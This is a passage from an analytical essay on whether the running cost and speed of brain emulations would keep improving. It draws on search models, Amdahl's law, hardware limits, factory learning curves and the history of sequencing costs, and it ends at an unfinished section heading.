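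Real designs link some parts more tightly than others. A part can improve through work on it directly or on another part that affects it, and in the long run most of its progress comes through the route with the fewest linked parts. The part whose easiest route still has the most linked parts eventually accounts for most of the cost. The number of linked parts on that route is the design complexity, d*, and the general exponent is 1/(γd*). If a single part limits overall improvement in this way, simulated costs stay level for long stretches and then drop suddenly, even though the search process hasn't changed. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their chance improvements come at different times and the total cost falls more smoothly.

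Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, looked for this effect in 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. They could not obtain diagrams of how the parts of each technology depend on one another, so they searched patents for six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tend to appear where one part causes trouble for another. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation. Word counts are a crude measure and depend partly on how lawyers in each field write patents, but the result is in the direction the model implies. All 27 technologies also improved exponentially over time, which is compatible with a power law in the number of attempts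 if that number was growing exponentially too.

### Shortcuts that disturb something else

Some ways of saving computation in an em, such as skipping the updates of idle synapses, affect almost nothing else. Simplifying a type of neuron is riskier. If the simplified neurons fire slightly early, thousands of others receive their spikes early, the learning rules may strengthen the wrong synapses, and programmers may have to retune other cells to keep activity stable. If a shortcut affects ten functions and each independently has an even chance of still working, all ten will work about once in a thousand tries.

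Nobody knows how high d would be for an em. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that combine mechanical, electrical and optical parts. Chip designers can isolate components from one another because the components pass only information, at very low power. Parts in the other machines have to transmit a lot of power efficiently, which makes them depend on one another. The power also causes side effects such as heat. An em would run on chips, but it would copy a brain, which no engineer divided into modules. Its programmers could probably separate the computing tasks much more easily than the biological ones.

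Every shortcut also needs testing, and small shortcuts need as much testing as large ones. Halving an em's cost takes 69 shortcuts that each save 1 per cent, and so 69 rounds of testing, while a single shortcut that halved the cost would need only one. To be 95 per cent confident that a shortcut causes trouble in fewer than one situation in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent, trouble-free trials. Even then, 69 shortcuts that each cause trouble in one situation in a thousand could together affect about one situation in fifteen. Showing that the combined rate is no more than one in a thousand would take about 200,000 trouble-free trials for each shortcut.

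The staff could save work by testing shortcuts in batches. If a batch of 69 failed because of one harmful shortcut, they could find it in about seven rounds by repeatedly removing half the suspects and testing again. This works less well when two shortcuts are harmless separately but harmful together, since 69 shortcuts form 2,346 pairs. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* describes a similar problem in solar power, where engineers have to consider how planned changes affect one another as well as whether the system still works after each one.

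Testers would find the common failures first. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a paper about learning in general, describes a model that fits this situation. It defines a learner's level as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already met, mastered and not forgotten. If an em's life consisted of 100 equally common kinds of situation, 100 random tests would miss 37 of them on average, 200 would miss 13, and 500 would probably miss none or one. If some kinds were very rare, the last failures would take far longer to find. The model produces exponential curves, power laws or S-curves, depending on how common the situations are and how readily the learner masters them.

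### Searchers who are not blind

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the searchers in their model try changes at random, without using any knowledge of the technology, and that an intelligent designer should do better. Yudkowsky emphasises this difference much more. In one of the posts that he and Hanson reprint, he writes that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent elements in an afternoon, whereas natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex design from scratch. In his 2013 paper he calculates that a gene that raises fitness by 3 per cent takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, and has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel because useful intermediate forms are rare, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards.

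Some kinds of foresight help much more than others. Suppose an engineer can reject nine out of ten bad designs without trying them. In the uniform case, the project then reaches any given cost with about a tenth of the trials, but the next tenfold cost reduction still takes ten times as many trials. An engineer who understands why four parts are linked can adjust three of them to suit a change in the fourth, or redesign them so that they no longer interact. This might take about 10 attempts where blind search needs 940. The advantage grows as the cost falls, because blind search then finds improvements less often.

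Yudkowsky argues that even natural selection, which searches blindly, did not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Stronger selection for intelligence over that time may have hidden a growing difficulty in finding improvements, but he thinks selection could not have strengthened much, because mutations with very small benefits rarely spread. He concludes that if natural selection could keep improving brains, engineers should find it easier to make improvements over the same range.

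The blog post *Why AI may not foom* points out a gap in the argument. Evolution could also enlarge the brain, pack its neurons more densely and supply it with more energy, so evolution's record is weak evidence about how long improvements to software alone would continue. It is even weaker evidence about the cost of an em, because natural selection was making brains more capable, whereas programmers cutting that cost want to run the same mind with less computing. Yudkowsky's comparison of engineers with evolution is a good reason to doubt exponents derived from random trial, but it is not evidence that there are many useful shortcuts.

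### New designs to search

The calculations so far have also assumed that the range of possible designs is fixed. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) drops this assumption. In the model, applied researchers search a given distribution of possible designs, while basic researchers shift that distribution through their discoveries. If both groups keep working at a constant rate, technology eventually advances at the pace of basic knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap between the best technology in use and what basic knowledge makes possible, but it does not raise the long-run rate of advance.

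This describes an em project well. Its programmers might make 1,000 trials with a detailed model of neurons and reach a cost of 0.051, almost at the floor of 0.05. Suppose neuroscientists then show that a model needing a tenth of the computing is good enough. The new designs cost between 0.005 and 0.1, and the best of the first ten should cost about 0.014. Those ten trials cut the cost nearly fourfold, while 900 trials in the old range had achieved almost nothing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes earlier models, including those of Muth, Auerswald and McNerney, for leaving out this exchange between science and technology. The criticism is right, but including the exchange makes part of the forecast depend on neuroscience, where it is hard to predict when the next useful discovery will come.

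What people need from a technology can also change. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), technologies and the problems they solve develop together. As a small example, some of the teams simulating the piece of cortex turned from speed to compactness and found new savings there.

Combining ideas is another way to enlarge the search. Jones points out that N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If researchers can evaluate recipes as fast as their number grows, and the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity can grow exponentially even when very good recipes are extremely rare. For an em, 20 optional shortcuts give about a million combinations. Researchers would have to evaluate these, and testing whether a person is still sane takes much longer than timing a piece of code. Without a theory that excludes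 most combinations in advance, the project could test only a small fraction of the total.

### The order of the easy wins

The derivation also assumes that the random designs are alternatives, so only the cheapest one counts. If a project instead has 100 compatible shortcuts, each of which saves 2 per cent and takes a week to install, the hundredth week brings the same proportional saving as the first. Improvement then stops abruptly, with the cost at about an eighth of its original level. Returns diminish before that point only if the shortcuts differ and the staff first choose those that save the most for the effort. In that case, the staff's foresight causes the slowdown by bringing the best results forward.

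People cannot always choose the easiest improvements first. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* gives an example from mathematics. Proving that five colours are enough for any map takes half a page, but the proof for four colours takes hundreds of pages, and nobody could have known this before solving the problem. A project might likewise spend a year on a shortcut that looks easy and then find a better one by chance.

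Early successes can also make later ones easier, as in Bostrom's jigsaw puzzle. Yudkowsky's historical example is farming, which led to surpluses and cities, and through them to writing and full-time specialists. For an em, every cut in running cost makes the next round of tests cheaper. The growth equation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows past progress to make further improvement either harder or easier. It is therefore reasonable to expect diminishing returns when a project is working through a fixed list of shortcuts, but they are not mathematically necessary.

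### Key insights or many small improvements

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much progress would come from a few important ideas. For Yudkowsky, an insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did, so that people who have it do not need to search for each solution separately. He expected that programmers with insights into intelligence could gain sudden advantages over those without them, and that an AI could make similar jumps once it could do AI theory itself.

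Hanson accepted the definition but replied that insights vary enormously in scope. He thought their scope probably follows something like a power law, with many insights that help with a narrow range of problems and a few that help with a wide range. The wide ones give a lasting advantage, while the narrow ones are useful only as long as their problems matter. This fits his expectation that small improvements would bring most of an em's savings.

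A power law by itself is compatible with fast improvement either lasting or slowing. A large shortcut might divide an em's cost by 10, a medium one by 1.26, and a small one by 1.023. It would then take about ten medium shortcuts, or a hundred small ones, to match the large one. The outcome depends on how quickly the number of shortcuts rises as they get smaller.

| Shortcuts available (large, medium, small) | Saving from the large one | Saving from the medium ones | Saving from the small ones |
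|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1, 10, 100 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1, 20, 400 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Hanson's claim that most gains come from small improvements holds only if emulation resembles the last row, and he gave no figures to show that it would. Jones offers some indirect support from the economy as a whole. Steady growth requires only a constant number of valuable ideas each year if each brings a large proportional gain, but a rising number if each gain is small. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which suggests that the gains are small, although people also have other reasons to patent and publish more.

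The evidence on emulation is mixed. The 20-fold gain on the SpiNNaker machine came from several changes, none of them a new theory of the brain. But in the worked example of a first emulation, skipping idle updates alone reduced the computing 44-fold, and by the Roadmap's estimates, finding that spiking neurons were enough could reduce it 10,000-fold. Programmers already know how to skip idle updates, so a competent project might do it from the start and have only the smaller programming gains left after its first success. Nobody yet knows whether spiking neurons are enough. That finding might look like one key insight in a history of the project, but researchers might need thousands of small experiments, on one type of cell after another, before they could rely on it.

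## Parts of the system that do not speed up

An improvement can be easy to find and still achieve little, because it speeds up only one part of a system. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made this argument about computers, and engineers now write it as a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a task runs s times faster and the rest runs as before, the speed of the whole task rises by a factor of

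1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The two terms in the denominator are the times the two parts take after the speedup, as fractions of the original total. For example, a job might take 100 hours, of which 95 are spent on work that can be made faster.

| Speed of the 95-hour part | Hours for the whole job | Speed of the whole job | Share of time spent on the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 34% |
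| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 | 98% |

The job can never take less than 5 hours, so it can run at most 20 times as fast. The first tenfold improvement saves 85.5 hours, the second saves 8.6, and the third saves less than one. The programmers may find the third as easily as the first, but by then nearly all the remaining time is spent on the part they have not sped up. The same thing happened with the example em, where skipping idle synapses made 98 per cent of the computing 800 times smaller but the total only 44 times smaller.

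In his paper, Amdahl observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a specialized machine might halve it but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors would not speed up housekeeping, because it had to happen in sequence, so he estimated that a machine with many processors could run at most five to seven times as fast as a single processor. He concluded that designers should keep making single processors faster. He also admitted that engineers had overcome every earlier bottleneck, and that nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next.

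### One step of an emulation

A brain simulation has to finish one step of simulated time before it starts another, because what a neuron does next depends on the spikes other neurons have just sent it. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond, a computer running an em at human speed has 100 microseconds to compute it. It has 20 microseconds at five times human speed, 10 at ten times, and 1 at a hundred times.

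If the builders of the example em have made the programming savings and deleted two-fifths of the synapses, the remaining 100 trillion synapses, at 16 bytes each, fill the memory of 20,000 H100 chips. Each chip then handles 4.3 million neurons. A neuron needs 345 operations per step, so a chip doing about 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second takes 11 microseconds to work through its neurons. At five times human speed, that leaves 9 microseconds of each step for synapses and messages. At ten times, the step ends before the chip has finished its neurons. At a hundred times, the whole step lasts about as long as one round trip on a fast network. Senk and colleagues give delays of 0.5 microseconds for a modern connection and 5 microseconds for an older one.

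Even five times human speed may be optimistic. If each synapse receives one spike a second, about 500,000 of the 5 billion synapses on a chip need an update in every step. Reading and writing 64 bytes for each moves 32 megabytes, which takes almost 11 microseconds at the memory's full rate of 3 terabytes a second. But memory rarely delivers scattered data at its full rate. At a third of that rate, the traffic would take 32 microseconds and limit the em to about three times human speed.

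Memory determines the number of chips, and an em needs the same amount of memory at any speed, so below some speed, slowing it further saves almost nothing. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson estimates that this speed is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. In the example it is above human speed, because a chip that must access any synapse's data within microseconds has to keep all the synapse data in fast, expensive memory. A very slow em could keep most of its synapse data on cheap disks.

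The project could buy more chips than the memory requires and give each one fewer neurons, but some delays would stay the same. Senk and colleagues cite a measurement in which starting a piece of work on a GPU took at least 2.5 microseconds. The program GeNN does this four times per step for the cortical model, and these starts alone limit it to about ten times real-time speed. The table is based on one such start and one network round trip per step, 3.5 microseconds in total, and leaves out the synapses.

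| Chips | Microseconds per step | Speed relative to a person | Chip-hours per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 2,900 |
| 40,000 | 9.0 | 11 | 3,600 |
| 80,000 | 6.3 | 16 | 5,000 |
| 320,000 | 4.2 | 24 | 13,400 |

This em could not run faster than 29 times human speed, however many chips it used. At human speed, it uses 20,000 chips, so each hour of thought takes 20,000 chip-hours. Running it faster adds few chip-hours per hour of thought at first, but each further increase in speed adds more than the last.

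*Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) describes a simulation of 20,480 neurons that ran slightly faster than real time, computing ten seconds of activity in 9.15 seconds. Using more than 32 processes did not make it any faster. The network produced only about 60 spikes per simulated millisecond, at 12 bytes each, so the processes had very little data to exchange. The fixed delay of each exchange limited the speed.

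The Fudan simulation shows something similar at a much larger scale. Its speed of 1/120 of real time was the slowest of three results. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, report that one simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. Extrapolating roughly to no firing still leaves around 50 seconds. If that is right, handling spikes instantly would have sped up the quietest run by only about 30 per cent.

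Better programming would ease some of these limits. The 2018 team exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond. If the em did the same at a hundred times human speed, each exchange could take up to 10 microseconds, provided no spike had to reach another chip in less than a simulated millisecond. Every step would still need 11 microseconds of arithmetic.

### Hanson's faster machines

All these figures assume chips that exist now. Hanson expects ems to run far faster. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed up to at least a million times human speed. According to the chapter *Variations*, the first ems run at about human speed, but most soon run at 250 to 4,000 times that.

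Hanson derives the million-fold speedup in another chapter, *Scales*. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of such a circuit, the emulation would run a million times as fast as a brain. Hanson adds that this requires energy and cooling cheap enough to make such circuits profitable.

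Hanson's figure differs from the example's mostly because one chip in the example simulates 4.3 million neurons in turn, while his calculation gives every neuron its own circuit. He expects highly parallel hardware specialized for emulation. Twenty milliseconds contain 200 of the example's steps, so each circuit would have 50 cycles for a step that now takes 345 operations. A circuit that did several operations at once might be fast enough, but the machine would need 86 billion such circuits, running at over a hundred times the clock speed of an ordinary processor.

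A fast em would also have to be small. Hanson estimates that circuit boards, which carry signals at half the speed of light, are at least a million times as fast as nerve fibres, which carry them at up to 120 metres a second. Using this ratio as the limit on an em's speed assumes that its hardware is no larger than a brain. In a computer hall 100 metres long, signals would travel over 600 times as far, and the limit would fall to about two thousand times human speed, which is still faster than his typical em.

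The BrainScaleS system runs 10,000 times faster than biological neurons because each of its neurons has its own circuit, which shows that the approach can work on a small scale. Hanson's speeds are therefore plausible for some later machine, but they are a poor guide to the first em. Its builders would probably use chips already on sale and would still be changing the model too often to fix it in hardware.

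### When clock rates stopped rising

Hanson's fastest circuits already switch in laboratories, but ordinary processors run far slower, and the gap has hardly narrowed in twenty years. A processor's clock sets the pace of its elementary steps. *CPU DB*, a database of microprocessor history, begins with the Intel 4004 of 1971, which ran at up to 740 kilohertz. By the end of 2004, the fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast, which works out to a doubling every 2.7 years. In 2024 the fastest reached about 6 gigahertz for short periods, whereas the earlier rate of doubling would have taken them to several hundred gigahertz.

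Processor clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, manufacturers used to double the number of transistors on a chip every two or three years while getting 2.8 times as many switching events from each unit of energy. Twice as many transistors could then each switch 1.4 times as often on the same power. In more recent generations, energy efficiency has only doubled. The extra transistors use up the whole gain, so the clock speed has to stay the same.

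The earlier pattern, called Dennard scaling, depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. It broke down in the mid-2000s, when lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through switched-off transistors. Manufacturers started putting several processors on one chip instead. *Looking Back and Looking Forward* attributes this change to slow wires as well as limits on power.

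Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test between 2017 and 2024, and the scores keep rising although clock rates do not. Anyone who judged by clock rate alone would have concluded about twenty years too early that progress in computing had ended. But much of the later improvement came from doing more things at once, which helps only with work that can be divided. Amdahl's advice to concentrate on single processors served designers well for almost forty years before they had to abandon it.

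Emulation is easy to split into parallel work, since a chip can update thousands of neurons at once. But memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than processors. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives two-year growth factors of 3 for peak processing speed, 1.6 for the rate at which memory supplies data, and 1.4 for the rate at which chips exchange it. Over ten years, these compound to factors of 243, 10 and 5. If an em's computer spent 80 per cent of each step on arithmetic, 10 per cent on memory and 10 per cent on messages between chips, ten years of such progress would make it 32 times as fast, and messages would then take up 59 per cent of each step.

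### Research that has to wait

Even if engineers solve all this and an em thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, its work may still depend on processes that do not speed up. Human neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how their synapses change. The em would experience a two-month wait as 167 years. A new chip typically spends about three months in the factory, and a new factory for advanced chips usually takes two years or more to build and equip.

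The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against forecasts of very rapid progress. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his argument as the claim that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought. Hanson partly agrees. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he notes that factors other than thinking speed may limit how quickly a project can be finished, and in *The Age of Em* he writes that the speed of ems "should not much increase growth".

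Take a team that needs ten rounds to develop a chip, each with nine months of design and three months in the factory.

| What changes | Months for the project | Speed relative to the human team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 1 |
| Designers think 1,000 times as fast | 30 | 4 |
| They also need only three rounds | 9 | 13 |
| The factory also takes half as long | 4.5 | 27 |

Thinking a thousand times as fast speeds up the project only fourfold, and thinking a million times as fast would add almost nothing more. The last two rows show why this limit is not fixed. Once the factory takes up nearly all the time, the designers have a strong reason to improve the factory or rely on it less.

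People can often redesign a slow step. Hanson expects ems to put up buildings quickly from modular units, and to control small bodies, since small limbs move faster. An em running at a thousand times human speed would naturally have a body about a millimetre tall. Such changes could speed up mechanical work a great deal, but shrinking the equipment would do much less for cells that need weeks to grow. Redesign also can't remove the signal delay set by the speed of light. Hanson calculates that two ems at that speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. He suspects that typical em speeds would slowly fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them.

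His own estimate that an em economy would double within weeks depends on a slow physical process too. He bases it partly on how long factories today take to produce their own mass in goods. This measure is doubtful for chips, because a plant that makes its own weight in chips has not made another plant, and some of the machines it needs are among the hardest things anyone manufactures. If ems could not speed up the construction of chip plants, the supply of computers they run on would grow much more slowly than he expects, at least until they found another way to make chips.

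More copies can sometimes substitute for speed. Amdahl's limit applies to a task of fixed size, and Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out in a note to a 2007 reprint of the paper that the sequential part can become negligible when the task grows with the machine. A thousand ems at human speed could run a thousand independent experiments at once, but they could not run even ten at once if each result decided what to try next. Senk and colleagues say this is often the case in their field, where researchers get the idea for the next simulation only from the outcome of the last. Copies also need more hardware than a faster em would. On present chips, five ems at human speed would need 100,000 chips in the example, while one em at five times human speed, if that speed could be reached, would need 20,000.

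Better planning looks more promising, because fast minds have more time for it. During a three-month wait for the factory, a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a person has 250 years to study earlier results and choose the next design. Simulation can also replace some experiments, though the most detailed kind is still very slow. According to the 2025 report, simulations that follow individual atoms cover a few microseconds at most, even on powerful machines, whereas the channels that let current into a neuron often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

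Cutting the cost of an em would involve less waiting of this kind than most research, because the staff can test most shortcuts on a computer. The slowest part of a test would often be running the em itself. If a shortcut might damage someone's memory over a year, the staff would have to simulate a year to find out. At five times human speed, that takes about ten weeks, however many copies they run.

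## What happened after the early gains in manufacturing and machines

The best evidence on how long easy improvement lasts comes from products that people have made and refined for decades. Factories have the oldest records. Theodore Wright, an engineer at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, began in 1922 to study how the cost of aeroplanes varied with the number built, and he published his results in 1936. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, gives the relation Wright proposed:

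average labour hours per plane = a × x^b

Here a is the number of hours needed for the first plane, x is the number built so far, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the average falls. On an "80 per cent curve", each doubling of x cuts the average to 80 per cent of its previous value, so b is log 0.8 / log 2, or about −0.32. This is an experience curve, and economists now call the general relation Wright's law.

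Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours and the factory builds 100 planes a year.

| End of year | Planes built | Average hours per plane | Fall during that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22,700 | 77% |
| 2 | 200 | 18,200 | 20% |
| 4 | 400 | 14,500 | 9% |
| 8 | 800 | 11,600 | 4% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 9,300 | 2% |

Each doubling of cumulative output saves 20 per cent, however many planes the factory has already built. But at a constant rate of production, each doubling takes longer than the last, so by the sixteenth year a manager would probably say that the factory had stopped improving. If cumulative output instead doubled every year, the factory would save 20 per cent every year.

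Wright assumed that the plane's design did not change in any major way. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* also notes that he measured improvements in manufacturing a fixed design and left out the gains from new designs. His result therefore applies only partly to ems. Copying an em costs almost nothing, so there is little manufacturing to improve, and a project can only cut the cost of a second of thought by changing the program. Factories are still useful evidence on whether people run out of improvements when they work on one thing for years.

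### Plateaus in factories

American factories built some aircraft models by the thousand during the Second World War, and two researchers at the RAND Corporation later searched the records for a point where the labour needed per plane stopped falling. According to dos Reis (1977) in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, the economist Armen Alchian examined graphs for the wartime programmes and saw no end to the decline, though he couldn't say what would have happened at much larger quantities. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, separated the labour in the same data by department and found that the total began to level off at about the 125th plane. Extending the straight line from the 100th plane to the 1,000th would have produced an error of about 25 per cent.

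Asher's explanation was mostly arithmetic. Suppose assembly and machining each take half the hours for the first plane, and that each doubling of output cuts assembly hours by 25 per cent and machining hours by 13 per cent. These figures are close to the averages the economist Werner Hirsch found at a large maker of machine tools. The first doubling saves 19 per cent of the total. By the tenth, machining accounts for four-fifths of the remaining hours and the doubling saves less than 16 per cent, although both departments are still improving at their original rates. The saving then falls towards 13 per cent, so this effect bends the line but doesn't produce a plateau. Asher also found sudden breaks in the records of some departments at high output, which the arithmetic does not explain. Hirsch fitted 22 curves to his manufacturer's records and accepted the straight line in every case.

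In 1959, Richard Conway and Andrew Schultz published the best-known report of plateaus outside aircraft manufacture. According to dos Reis, their Cornell University group studied one accounting machine at an IBM plant in detail and checked the results against samples from other machines. They advised IBM to expect hours to level off after 12 months for manufactured parts and after 18 to 24 months for final assembly.

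IBM's planners defined levelling off as the month in which the hours per unit fell by only 2 to 3 per cent. A factory with constant monthly output on an 80 per cent curve reaches this rate between the twelfth and sixteenth months, even if it goes on improving forever. This was a sensible rule for deciding when to stop counting on further savings, but it is weak evidence that the savings had stopped.

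The Cornell group also found that operators getting quicker at a fixed task contributed very little to the improvement. Most of it came from changes to tools, methods and the product that engineers and managers worked out. If that is typical, costs should level off when the engineers move to another product. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes something similar at the end of contracts, when managers transfer workers to other production lines and hours per unit stop falling and may rise.

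Nicholas Baloff studied the start of production in machine-intensive industries and reported in 1966 that output often leveled off. One of his explanations was that managers became unwilling to invest in the equipment needed for further improvement. In 1971 he extended the work to car assembly, clothing and large musical instruments, where people do more of the work by hand. He found it hard to predict plateaus or generalize about when they occurred.

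Improvements in productivity do not always require new investment. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow cited the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour of labour rose by about 2 per cent a year for fifteen years with no significant new investment. However, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson re-examined records from the wartime Liberty ship programme and concluded that new capital accounted for much of the improvement that earlier economists had credited to experience.

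*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, tracked defects at a car plant through its first year with a new set of models. Defects per car fell by about 70 per cent in eight weeks and much more slowly afterwards. A second shift of workers started with a defect rate about as low as that of the experienced first shift, which suggests that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and procedures. An em project would resemble this plant in one respect, since a programmer who fixes a fault in the shared software fixes it for every copy.

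How good the first version is also affects how fast later ones improve. According to a Boeing report that Colasuonno summarizes, more planning and tooling before production reduces the hours needed to build the first plane but slows later improvement, because less waste is left to remove. Bostrom expects the same of ems if computing power is scarce when the first one arrives.

These studies show that improvement in factories often appears to level off, and that moving the engineers elsewhere can cause this. But none of them recorded how much engineering effort went into each saving, so they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular process could have improved further.

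### Old designs and their replacements

Managers have often used S-curves to decide when to abandon a technology. Clayton Christensen tested this practice in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a pair of papers on makers of computer disk drives. Individual components followed S-curves, but the same component levelled off at very different performance in different companies. Some companies switched early from ferrite heads, the parts that read and write the disk, to new thin-film heads, but gained no strategic advantage. Others kept ferrite heads and got far better performance from them than the early switchers had thought possible.

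Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology will stop improving may cause the lack of progress as well as result from it. Engineers who expect a technology to mature stop working on it, and it then stops improving. The same could happen to ems. If a project's managers believed Hanson and moved their programmers to other work after the first two years, the running cost would level off as he forecast, and nobody would learn whether more savings were possible.

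In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets: lighting, computer memory, display monitors and printers. A single S-curve described them poorly. Most improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no progress followed by large gains, and rival technologies could overtake each other more than once. In a later summary, Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lamps. These stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Then a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again, even though fifteen years without progress would have been good evidence that the technology was finished.

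The trend in costs looks much smoother. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) covers costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic components and energy equipment. Many of them became cheaper at a fairly steady percentage rate for up to several decades.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sood and Tellis followed the best performance of one technology at a time, so a single invention shows up as a step. The price of a transistor or a tonne of plastic is an average over many factories, each combining many processes, so the steps largely even out, as they can in McNerney's model. The smooth curve is the right guide to what a buyer will pay. But in the first years only one or a few projects would produce ems, so the cost of an em would more likely fall in steps.

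The data don't show what drove the regular declines. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production (Wright's law) predicted them only slightly better than the calendar alone (Moore's law, which they applied to technologies of every kind). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reported a similar result from a different test. The two rules imply nearly the same path when production grows exponentially, as it did for most of these goods. Causation can also run from price to production, because people buy more when prices fall.

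Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried to separate these effects in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, using data on American production during the Second World War. The army ordered weapons because it was fighting a war rather than because they had become cheap. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that continued regardless of output. The split could differ in peacetime or in other industries, but it suggests that producing more of something is only part of why it gets cheaper.

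Performance at a task can keep improving for centuries even as each technology used for it levels off. The clearest long record is of the speed of Atlantic crossings. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, estimates that the average speed of transatlantic sailing ships took about 300 years to double. The speed of steamships doubled in about 50 years, and that of aircraft doubled twice in less than 40. The table lists speeds from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) at which a military payload could have crossed the Atlantic.

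| Year | Method | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Sailing ship (Columbus's second voyage) | 5.8 |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 |
| 1919 | Converted bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 |
| 1957 | R-7 ballistic missile | about 10,000 |

The new method was not always better at first. Korzekwa notes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Aircraft, by contrast, were already several times as fast as any liner by 1919, but until then none could carry enough fuel to fly across. They had been getting faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic crossing record.

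Something similar could happen with ems. Programmers might spend years fixing a simplified neuron model that runs a hundred times faster but makes the em confused or forgetful. Anyone who followed only the cost of sane ems would see it level off and then fall a hundredfold when the simplified model passed the tests.

### The cost of reading a genome

The cost of DNA sequencing fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again within a single generation. From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing one human genome at the centres it funded, including labour, equipment and overheads.

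| Period | Cost of one genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to October 2014 | $7,700 to $5,700 | 7 years |
| October 2014 to October 2015 | $5,700 to $1,250 | 5 or 6 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 5 years |

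The cost of sequencing a genome collapsed after 2007 because machines with a new design replaced the older ones. The older machines separated DNA fragments by size in thin tubes, about a hundred samples at a time. The new ones fixed millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. A forecaster in 2007 who extended the trend of the previous six years would have expected a genome to cost over a million dollars in 2011, more than a hundred times the actual cost.

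After 2014, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by more than three-quarters in a year, although the same forecaster could by then have argued that the new design was exhausted. The cost fell largely because the manufacturer Illumina brought out a much faster system, which it sold at first only in sets of ten machines for about $10 million. Illumina supplied most of the world's sequencers at the time and had little reason to cut prices further. Competition returned in 2022, as some of Illumina's important patents approached expiry. Illumina announced machines that would bring the cost of a genome down to about $200, and a new company, Ultima Genomics, offered $100. Ultima cut its price to $80 in February 2025. The companies' figures cover mainly the chemicals and other supplies, so comparing them with the institute's $525 overstates the fall since 2022.

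The design determined the pace of improvement in 2007, and the market probably did for much of the time since. There is no sign that physics did. The slow periods are also a warning that em prices could stay high even as running costs fall, because a company that owned the only working em could keep its price just below a human wage.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

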